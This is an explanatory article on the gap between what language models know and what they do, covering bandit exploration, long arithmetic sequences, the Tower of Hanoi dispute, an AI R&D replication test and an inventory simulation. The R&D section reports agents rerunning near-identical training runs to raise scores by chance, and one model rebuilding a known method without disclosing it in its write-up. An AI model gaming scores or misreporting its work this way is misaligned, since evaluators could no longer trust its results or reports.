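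What counts as a mistake therefore depends on the particular model's abilities. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) determined separately for each model when it needed a calculator. They ran four small models ten times on each of 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. If a model failed a problem at least once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. When they then made a calculator available, the models' choices about using it did not match their needs on 26.5–54.0% of problems.

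The more serious of these disagreements is going without a calculator when one is needed, because that may produce a wrong answer, while using one unnecessarily only wastes a little time. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of problems and went without it when it was needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B went without a calculator it needed on 39.0%.

Stronger models can also do very well with a limited range of strategies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 80 competition problems for which people had published 217 different strategies. The models solved 95–100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several, they produced between 110 and 184 valid strategies. Asking for several solutions also seems to have hurt Claude's accuracy. It solved eight problems only when asked for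 one solution, and one problem only when asked for several.

The models that searched for a law already in the table may not have made much of a mistake either. The search takes only one extra step, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reasonably prefer a result it can verify. Claude Opus 4.6 used the table every time for the three easiest requests, but in only 16% and 0% of trials for the two hardest, where a check would be most useful. Continuing to search was riskier for Claude Haiku 4.5, which could have answered many of those questions correctly. But the basic prompt hadn't told it that its actions were limited or that an unanswered question would count as wrong.

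## Slot-machine problems in which a model computes the best choice and makes another

An experimenter can also ask a model to work out the best choice and then make a choice in the same answer, and check whether the two agree. Schmied and colleagues did this in *Learning to Play* (2026) with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem about learning by trial and error. It is named after slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. The player faces an imaginary machine with several arms that can pay differently, and tries to find the best arm in as few pulls as possible.

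The player learns about an arm only by pulling it. *Exploitation* is pulling the arm that has paid best so far, and *exploration* is pulling another arm to learn more about it. A player who never explores may spend the whole game on a mediocre arm, while one who never stops exploring keeps pulling arms that are clearly bad.

Researchers measure the cost of bad choices as *regret*, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as:

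Regret(T) = T × r* − (r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_T))

T is the number of pulls, r* is the average payout of the best arm, and r(a₁), r(a₂) and so on are the average payouts of the arms the player pulled. Suppose arms A, B and C pay 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 on average. In a game of 50 pulls, always choosing C would earn about 40. A player who pulls A 40 times and B 10 times can expect 24, so the regret is 16.

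### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A player who doesn't know these averages can use the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB). It gives each arm a value and pulls the arm with the highest one:

UCB(a) = average reward from a so far + α √(ln t / N(a))

Here t is the number of pulls so far, N(a) is how many of them went to arm a, and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the player pulls the arm more often. An untried arm counts as having infinite value, so the player tries every arm once before comparing them.

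Suppose the player has pulled A six times, with an average of 0.6, and B three times, with an average of 0.5, but has never tried C. UCB picks C, which happens to pay only 0.2. With α = √2, the values after these ten pulls are:

| Arm | Pulls | Average so far | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| B | 3 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

The rule selects C again, although C has the lowest average, because a single pull is weak evidence. In this example, C is the best arm and its first payout was low by chance. A player who went by averages alone would return to A and might never learn that C is better.

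### Gemma's calculations and choices

Schmied and colleagues gave this kind of problem to Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024. The arms were coloured buttons, and the prompt listed every earlier press and its payout. At each step, the researchers instructed the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a value for every button (approximately, if necessary), and choose according to those values. The model played 64 problems of 50 steps each, making 3,200 decisions. The researchers left out the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 because those models struggled to compute the values.

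A program calculated the true UCB values from the same history. The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. They sorted the choices into three kinds. An *optimal* choice was the button with the highest UCB value. A *greedy* choice was the button with the highest value among those the model had already tried, unless that button was also optimal. Any other choice was labeled *other*.

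| | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Reasoning incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The paper describes the main result in two ways, as 58% greedy choices and as 64%. The six cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all decisions. The 58% is therefore the share of all decisions in which the model reasoned correctly and chose greedily, although the paper's caption describes it as a share of the correct cases. The true share of the correct cases is 58.1 / 90.3, or 64%. By the same calculation, the model followed correct reasoning with the optimal choice 24% of the time. (The paper's text also gives the share of correct reasoning as 87% in some places and 89% in another, while the top row adds up to 90.3%. These differences don't affect the conclusion.)

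The definition of "greedy" matters more. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best overall, and choosing it counts as optimal, so a choice can be greedy only while at least one button remains untried. Greedy choices made up 65% of all decisions, so the model had an untried button available for at least 65% of its decisions. UCB would have tried every button in the first few steps.

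On those steps, the model needs no real arithmetic to find the right answer and only has to write "infinity" next to a button it hasn't pressed. At least 58.1 of the 90.3 points for correct reasoning came from such steps, so the high score doesn't show that Gemma could usually weigh averages against bonuses.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the same mistake is counted. If one button is still untried after step 10 and the model never presses it, all 40 remaining decisions count as mistakes. The 58% could come from a strong tendency to avoid untried buttons, without any other difficulty in acting on what the model had worked out.

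"Greedy" also has a slightly unusual meaning here. In the three-arm example, just before the first pull of C, A has a UCB value of 1.46 and B has 1.71, so choosing B would count as "greedy", while choosing A, the arm with the best average, would count as "other".

### A slip within the reasoning

Schmied and colleagues published one of Gemma's answers. The model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times, and had not tried any others. It wrote the UCB formula correctly and calculated values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The correct values are 1.58 and 1.62, so it ranked the two correctly. It gave the other buttons an infinite value and wrote, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and chose it.

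The model's choice agrees with its stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts the values calculated a few lines earlier. The error in this answer therefore came in the reasoning, after the calculation and before the choice. The scoring still counts the reasoning as correct because it depends only on the values.

Each of the three failures could produce this answer. Gemma may not have understood that an infinite value means "press this now", which would be a knowledge failure. It may have lost track of the infinite values when it compared the buttons, which would be an execution failure. Or it may have strongly tended to repeat a button that had paid well, and written a justification for that choice. That would be a use failure, though not a production deficiency, because the prompt included an instruction to use UCB.

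The researchers tried stronger prompts, instructing the model to prioritize untried actions and explaining that an infinite value is strictly better than any other. They report similar results, which makes it less likely that the model simply didn't know the rule. But these experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them.

UCB is also not always the best policy for such a short game. With 20 arms, it needs 20 of its 50 pulls to try each arm once, and both Gemma 2 9B and 27B ended with lower regret than UCB. With 10 arms, UCB did better than the models. An agent that ignores UCB in a short game with many arms may therefore do well, even though it is disobeying its instructions.

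### How much models explore on their own

Without instructions to follow UCB, Gemma also explored too little. In problems with ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried 6.5 of them on average when they reasoned in writing, and the 2B model tried four. When they had to answer without reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps, and did not explore more in games of 100 steps. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same general pattern.

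Earlier models had this problem too. In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of past results prepared by another program. Nie and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark supplied the button problems, also found that models did not explore reliably. They studied training models on examples of expert play.

Gemma 2 27B explored more when Schmied and colleagues labelled the arms with numbers instead of colours, trying almost nine of the ten. The model evidently had some tendency to explore that the colour labels did not bring out, which points to a use failure.

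A small model that keeps pressing the same button can look greedy, but it may be copying the pattern in its prompt. When the researchers filled the history with repeated presses of one button, the 2B model chose that button in 96% of cases, although another had paid better. The 27B model did so in only 14%.

### What the remedies suggest about the cause

The most revealing remedy was to try every arm once at the start and then let the model choose. Schmied and colleagues report that this greatly reduced regret for all three sizes of Gemma and brought the 27B model nearly to the level of UCB. The model could choose well once it had some information about each arm, but without help it did not explore enough to get that information.

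But the remedy carries out the first part of UCB for the model, so it can't show whether the model failed to explore because it didn't know that it should. It also removes the only situation in which a greedy mistake is possible. In a short game, a player who has tried every arm may do well just by favouring the ones with high averages, so near-optimal play after the forced trials doesn't prove that Gemma was applying the rest of the UCB rule.

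Another remedy was to train the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the reasoning they wrote before each choice, with the payouts as reward. Regret generally fell. In problems with ten arms, the share of arms that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points after 30,000 training updates, although it had fallen after the first 10,000. Training also made the 2B model less likely to copy the most frequent button in its history. With up to ten repeats, it chose that button 35% of the time, down from 70%.

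Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They trained the two smaller models, which had struggled to compute UCB values, and measured their regret, exploration and copying. They did not repeat the comparison between computed values and choices.

A model can achieve lower regret without exploring better. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained 7B models on bandit problems and tested them in games of 300 steps. The trained models had lower regret than the original model but more often abandoned the best arm permanently. Within a game, they tended to choose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. Rewarding a model for payouts can teach it to exploit its early results more consistently, which works well on average but badly when those results are misleading.

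When Schmied and colleagues gave the model one extra point of reward during training each time it tried a new arm in a game, it tried about 70% of the arms, up from 50%, and its regret fell further. So the model could learn to explore when exploring was rewarded immediately. Ordinary payouts may have been too weak an incentive, because the benefit of trying a new arm often comes many steps later. This explanation fits equally well whether or not the model already knew that exploration was useful.

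The researchers also trained models to imitate UCB, using 32,000 games and 1.6 million decisions. One set of examples contained only the choices, and the other included the calculations. Training on either set reduced regret to about UCB's level. This rules out a simple inability to carry out a policy that explores. But the examples also supplied the policy, so this result doesn't show whether the models already knew it.

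More room for reasoning also helped. During reinforcement learning, a limit of 16 or 64 tokens per answer led to poor play, while doubling the usual limit from 256 to 512 brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained 2B model with it. The small model seems to have needed written steps to use its past results, which suggests execution was part of its trouble. That explanation fits the 27B model's gap less well, because that model had 2,048 tokens for each decision and usually computed the right values.

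### The same test on two 7B models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (January 2026) reused the UCB test in *PaperGuide* to check a new training method. They had trained a 7B model to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. They hoped that separating planning from action would narrow the knowing-doing gap. In the test, the model had to compute the values of three arms and then select one. As in the original, there were 64 problems of 50 steps each.

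| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PaperGuide-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 13.7% of steps | 16.5% of steps |
| Reasoning correct and right arm chosen | 5.7% of steps | 8.3% of steps |
| Right arm chosen when reasoning was correct | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Reasoning correct but wrong arm chosen | 8.0% of steps | 8.2% of steps |

Wang and colleagues interpret the rise from 41.6% to 50.3% as a reduction in the gap. The trained model did act on correct reasoning more reliably, but the share of all steps on which it reasoned correctly and then chose wrongly hardly changed, because it also reasoned correctly more often. The two percentages also cover different steps, because each model reasoned correctly on its own set of problems and histories. If the trained model's correct cases were easier to act on, that alone could raise its percentage.

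The larger problem for both models was identifying the right arm, which they failed to do on more than 83% of steps. Random guessing among three arms would be right about a third of the time, so their result suggests a systematic error. The models may have repeated the same mistake in the calculation, or written their values in a form that the scoring program could not read. Either way, making the models act on their correct reasoning would have fixed only about 8% of steps. Unlike Gemma 2 27B, which mainly failed to choose arms it had already identified as best, these models mainly needed help with the calculation.

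### Newer models

No one appears to have published the UCB test on a frontier model from 2026. All the models tested are at least two years old or, like PaperGuide-7B, built on an older model. Most of the newer evidence about exploration doesn't show what the models knew.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested five models on choosing what to measure when measurements are noisy. It splits their shortfall into a loss from exploration and a loss from the final selection among the options examined. These losses were 0.93 and 0.16 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, and 0.94 and 0.06 for DeepSeek V3.1. For both models, as with Gemma, most of the loss came from exploration. However, the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and they were not asked to work out the best next measurement before choosing it.

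*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models can explore too little even with only two arms. Making the models' output more random changed how their behaviour looked but left the underlying strategy much the same.

Other recent models explore well under the right conditions. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on problems with three arms, varying the arms' names, the setting, the amount of noise, and the size and sign of the payouts. It scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. When the names were random strings and payouts had no noise, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, while Gemini's rose only to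 between 0.17 and 0.27. When payouts were negative instead of positive, the models explored much more and relied much less on the names.

Qwen could explore, since it did so when the names meant nothing. But its behavior with misleading labels isn't clearly a use failure, because trusting an informative label is often a good policy. When the labels were accurate, Qwen's regret was at most 0.03, well below UCB's. When they were misleading, it may have misjudged the situation, and it then explored too little to discover the mistake.

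*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) comes closer to comparing knowledge with action. Models read a history of a source's reports about which options had paid, together with a reliable record of the results. With the same history, one prompt asked whether the source was honest, and another asked which of two new options would pay. In some histories the source had reported the opposite of every result, so the right answer was the new option that the source said would not pay. Even on histories where Qwen models had correctly said that the source was lying, they followed its report on the new options more than 80% of the time.

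The paper compares this with Gemma's behaviour, but Gemma could see its own calculations when it chose. The Qwen models answered the two questions separately, so they could not see their verdict on the source when they chose an option. They may not have considered the source's honesty in the second prompt, or they may have recognised the lie without working out that they should reverse the report. Adding the correct verdict to the second prompt would help to separate these explanations. If the models still followed the report, failing to consider honesty could not be the whole cause.

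## Tasks in which the model is handed the plan

If an experimenter gives a model the right procedure for a task and the model still fails, not knowing the procedure cannot be the whole cause. The model may have ignored the procedure, which is a use failure, or made a mistake while following it, which is an execution failure. To tell these apart, the experimenter should use a task that leaves the model little choice but to follow the procedure.

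Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that comes close to this. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the experimenters name one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers, add them to a running total that starts at zero, and report the new total. In one example, the first turn's words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The second turn's words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

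The named words are the plan because they specify what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary supplies every fact the model needs. A model that looked up other words would almost certainly get the wrong total.

### How long models could keep a running total

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model one word per turn and required it to answer immediately, without written working. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, on 100 sequences each. All except the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences.

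In both families, larger models lasted longer. The task required neither factual knowledge nor planning, which people often cite to explain why larger models do better.

The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number each turn and at adding two numbers. When the researchers supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the running total, accuracy fell slowly over time, though less than in the full task. The models therefore had both basic skills, but had trouble mainly with keeping the total up to date while also looking things up.

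Some of the recorded errors were format mistakes rather than arithmetic slips. Qwen3-8B often wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer, and the researchers counted this as wrong because the rules forbade written working. For the other models, they put format mistakes at around 10% and concluded that these were not the main cause of failure.

### From the accuracy of one step to the length of a task

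A model can be nearly perfect on one turn and still fail within 15, because one mistake anywhere spoils the sequence. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that it never corrects a mistake. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find how long its chance of a perfect run stays above some level s, we set the two equal and take logarithms:

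pⁿ = s

n ln p = ln s

n = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). At 99.9% accuracy, that number rises to about 693. When the error rate is small, this 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would only raise the score from 99% to 99.9%. This is why Sinha and colleagues think that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

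METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same 50% threshold for software tasks but measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the task length at that threshold rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. If every 30 seconds of human work were one independent step, accuracy per step would have risen from 50% to 99.95%. But software work doesn't divide into equal, independent steps, and an agent can find and fix mistakes by running tests.

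Correcting mistakes makes the true horizon longer than the formula predicts, and differences between runs can too. For example, a model might have a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of its runs and 98% on the other half. For its average accuracy of 98.95%, the formula gives a 12% chance of completing 200 steps. The real chance is 42%, because the more accurate runs usually succeed and the others almost never do.

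The horizon is shorter than predicted if accuracy falls during the task, as happened with the running totals. At a constant 99% accuracy, Qwen3-32B would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns. It lasted fewer than 15, so its accuracy over those turns averaged about 95% at best.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons why accuracy might fall. A long conversation may be harder to work with regardless of its content, or a model's earlier mistakes may lead it to make more. To separate these, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

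With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. The small Gemma model that kept choosing whichever button filled its history may have had a similar problem.

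This finding complicates the idea of an execution failure. A large model can do the hundredth step almost every time if its earlier steps were correct, but it does the same kind of step less reliably if they contained errors, even with the same plan and dictionary. It evidently has the skill, so more practice at addition would probably be the wrong remedy.

Hiding the old answers worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when the researchers showed it only the most recent turns. This suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but many tasks depend on much earlier information. Telling models to recheck the previous total before continuing had mixed results. Gemma models that reasoned in writing improved at first, then ran out of room in the prompt sooner. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

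Those Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, so they did not need the help. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They may also have avoided self-conditioning because the set-up deleted their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Asking Gemma models to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, but the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the false history, which may have affected the result.

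Similar spirals of repeated mistakes seem to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues looked for them in another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that agents kept repeating a mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Some of these could be knowledge failures, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know any better.

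### Longer sums in a single turn

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Models that reasoned first did far better, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the accuracy per step, calculated with the formula, that would produce each result if steps were independent.

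| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The four would have scored almost the same on a test of single additions, yet GPT-5 could handle a sum 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

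Written reasoning probably helps by letting the model record intermediate totals. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because Gemma 3 12B improved only slightly when the researchers had it generate many direct answers, using a similar number of tokens in total, and take the most common one.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Sinha and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to a dispute from earlier in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

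The standard method for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive. To move ten discs, the player uses the same method to move the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini write out every move of Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models solved the smaller puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine discs. When the prompt included the recursive algorithm, they still failed at roughly the same size.

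The researchers found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less work than inventing one. But the models may already have known the recursive method, which is a standard exercise in programming courses, and in that case being given it would not have helped them. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models did know it, since they made many correct moves before their first mistake.

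With ten discs, the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100. A model that is right on 99% of moves makes its first mistake at move 100 on average. The next table shows how such a model would do on the whole puzzle if its mistakes were independent.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
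| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A small, steady error rate can look like a collapse, because the number of moves doubles with every disc. But it doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

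The experiment also does not establish that the models followed the algorithm. The prompt allowed them to use it as a scratchpad but did not require them to. Some of the failures could be failures to use the algorithm, like those of the models that kept searching for a law when instructed to use the table.

Critics suggested that the models had already memorised the algorithm, and that this was the only reason it hadn't helped. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues therefore added a second test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers on a line must change places. Including an algorithm in the prompt again brought no real improvement. But this algorithm is a search in which the model tries the possible moves one after another and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't indicate which move is right, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. The result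 is therefore weaker evidence about execution than the Tower of Hanoi result.

### Were the puzzles a fair test?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and raised three main objections. It credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One was about answer length. A user who repeated the experiment had seen a model stop with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not the 8,191 of a 13-disc one. As Lawsen acknowledged, most models failed at nine discs or fewer, well within the limit. The reply suggests that they chose to stop early. That would be closer to a use failure, or it might be a reasonable refusal to write out a thousand repetitive moves.

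In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed to where the wrong moves occurred. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence against shortening as the main cause, since a list that only stops early contains no illegal moves.

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues originally marked models wrong for not solving these cases, but later removed them. They argue that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

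Accumulated slips probably don't explain the failure in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it went wrong at about move 4. The researchers did not test it with an algorithm for River Crossing, and it may not have had one of its own. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, the similar collapses on the two puzzles have different causes, an execution failure in the Tower of Hanoi and a knowledge failure in River Crossing.

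To test the last objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the 32,767 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens each, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures.

The programs are good evidence that these models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer runs the programs. Both sides' results make sense if describing a procedure and performing it are separate skills. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can work through the steps themselves, which a program would make unnecessary.

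Critics had also blamed the randomness in how a model picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, and it failed at eight discs, where it had previously succeeded in 18.2% of attempts. Random choices were therefore not the main cause. But the rerun does not rule out accumulated mistakes, since the move to which a model assigns the highest probability can also be wrong. Without randomness, repeated attempts at the same puzzle should also give much the same answer, so the rerun amounts to little more than one attempt at each size.

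### Knowing a research method and getting it to work

The complete plan for the Tower of Hanoi fits in a few lines, but a research idea leaves much more for the person or model carrying it out to decide. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a recent method for training language models.

The method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then processes its attempt again with the feedback included and recalculates the probability of each token in the attempt. Training uses these better-informed probabilities to correct the model.

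Two of the agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods available to it. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both also repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Owen and Bye excluded those gains.

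While Epoch was finishing the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Both did better than the older models, but neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not say so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

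The gap between the older and newer models doesn't measure how much knowing about SDPO helped, because the newer models are also more capable and might have scored higher even without having seen the paper. But two models that knew of the method still fell short of it, so not knowing the idea can't fully explain failure on this task. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

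The newer models may still have lacked some knowledge, since a model can remember a paper's central idea but not the settings that make it work. Fable 5.1's attempt is also hard to classify. Its abandoned experiments suggest that it chose a good method first, couldn't get it to work, and then reasonably moved on. This would look like a use failure to someone who saw only the final submission, because the model knew a good method but submitted another one.

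Epoch also ran a comparison that keeps ability constant, by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. The model still scored below the original. The difference between its scores with and without the paper is a better estimate of how much the missing idea lowered its score. The remaining shortfall could come from poor execution or from practical details that the paper leaves out. The experimenters could separate these causes by also giving the same model a working implementation. They would also need to repeat the test with other methods, since SDPO may be unusually hard to reproduce.

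## An inventory simulation that scores diagnosis and ordering separately

An agent that manages a company's stock usually can't see everything it needs, unlike a model that adds up numbers or moves discs. If deliveries are late, the cause may be a blocked port or a failing supplier, and what the agent should order depends on which it is. STOCKTAKE, the simulation that Deb and Krishnan published in July 2026, scores the diagnosis and the ordering separately.

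The model runs the import desk of an electronics company for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Customers want about 20 units a week. Each week the model reads a report on stock, orders in transit, recent sales and indirect signs of trouble, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. It then decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which route.

A unit sent by sea through the Suez Canal costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, takes one week and bypasses the port. Each unit the company fails to supply costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. The model can also pay to inspect a delivery, or to learn the true state of the canal or of its main supplier.

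The simulation advances only if each order comes with a written rationale. Another model, GPT-5-mini, reads only the rationale and lists which of six possible problems it describes as current. Each run yields 26 written diagnoses to compare with the problems actually present.

### Hidden problems on a fixed schedule

The six problems concern demand, the main supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the canal. Each moves at random between normal and troubled states. For example, a clear port has a 6% chance each week of starting to build a backlog, and a backlog has a 30% chance each week of becoming full congestion. Full congestion then has an 85% chance of continuing each week, for at most eight weeks. Some of the signs are misleading. The supplier's scorecard shows its condition as one step better than it is, and canal traffic drops as far in a false alarm as in the first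 week of a real closure.

A program draws all these events from a seed (a starting number for its random choices) before the model begins, and nothing the model does can change them. On seed 1, for example, the port is congested from week 17 to week 24 under every policy. If one policy costs $500 less than another on that seed, the difference comes from the policies and not from the events. If the events varied between runs, experimenters would have to average over many runs to tell skill from luck.

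Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds from a pool of 200, leaving out those where responding to the signs of trouble would have made little difference. Twelve seeds have short, separate problems, 15 have long port congestion that overlaps with rising demand, and 23 have three or more problems at once.

### The two reference policies

The lower reference is a standard stock rule that ignores every sign of trouble. Each week it orders enough to bring stock plus orders in transit up to a fixed target:

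S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ = 20 is the average weekly demand, σ = 4 measures how much demand varies, and L = 4 is the number of weeks an order has to cover (three at sea and one until the next order). The safety margin depends on z, which comes from the two costs. A missing unit costs $20 and a spare one costs $1 a week, so the cheapest policy covers demand about 20 times out of 21, which gives a z of about 1.67. The target is then 80 + 1.67 × 4 × 2, or about 93 units.

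The upper reference is a program that reads the same weekly reports as the model and never sees the hidden states. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state. Suppose it gave a growing port backlog a 30% chance last week. A backlog becomes congestion 30% of the time, so the chance of congestion is 9% before the new report. If the reported berth wait is eight times as likely under congestion as otherwise (an invented figure), the odds rise from 9:91 to 72:91, a probability of 44%.

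To choose an action, the program samples about 200 possible futures from these probabilities. It works out what each action on a short list would cost in every future, and takes the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan average 20 runs of this program for each seed and score the model between the two references:

skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the Bayesian program)

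On seed 1, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet 5's skill is (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. It saved about a quarter as much, relative to the simple rule, as the Bayesian program did from the same reports.

### Why the reference must not know more than the model

Suppose that in some year the simple rule costs $9,000, the Bayesian program $7,000, and a third program that can see the true state of the port $5,000. A model that spends $7,000 has done as well as the Bayesian program. It spends $2,000 more than the third program because it can't see the port. Compared with the third program, it has closed only half the gap, which could be mistaken for knowing about the problems without acting on them.

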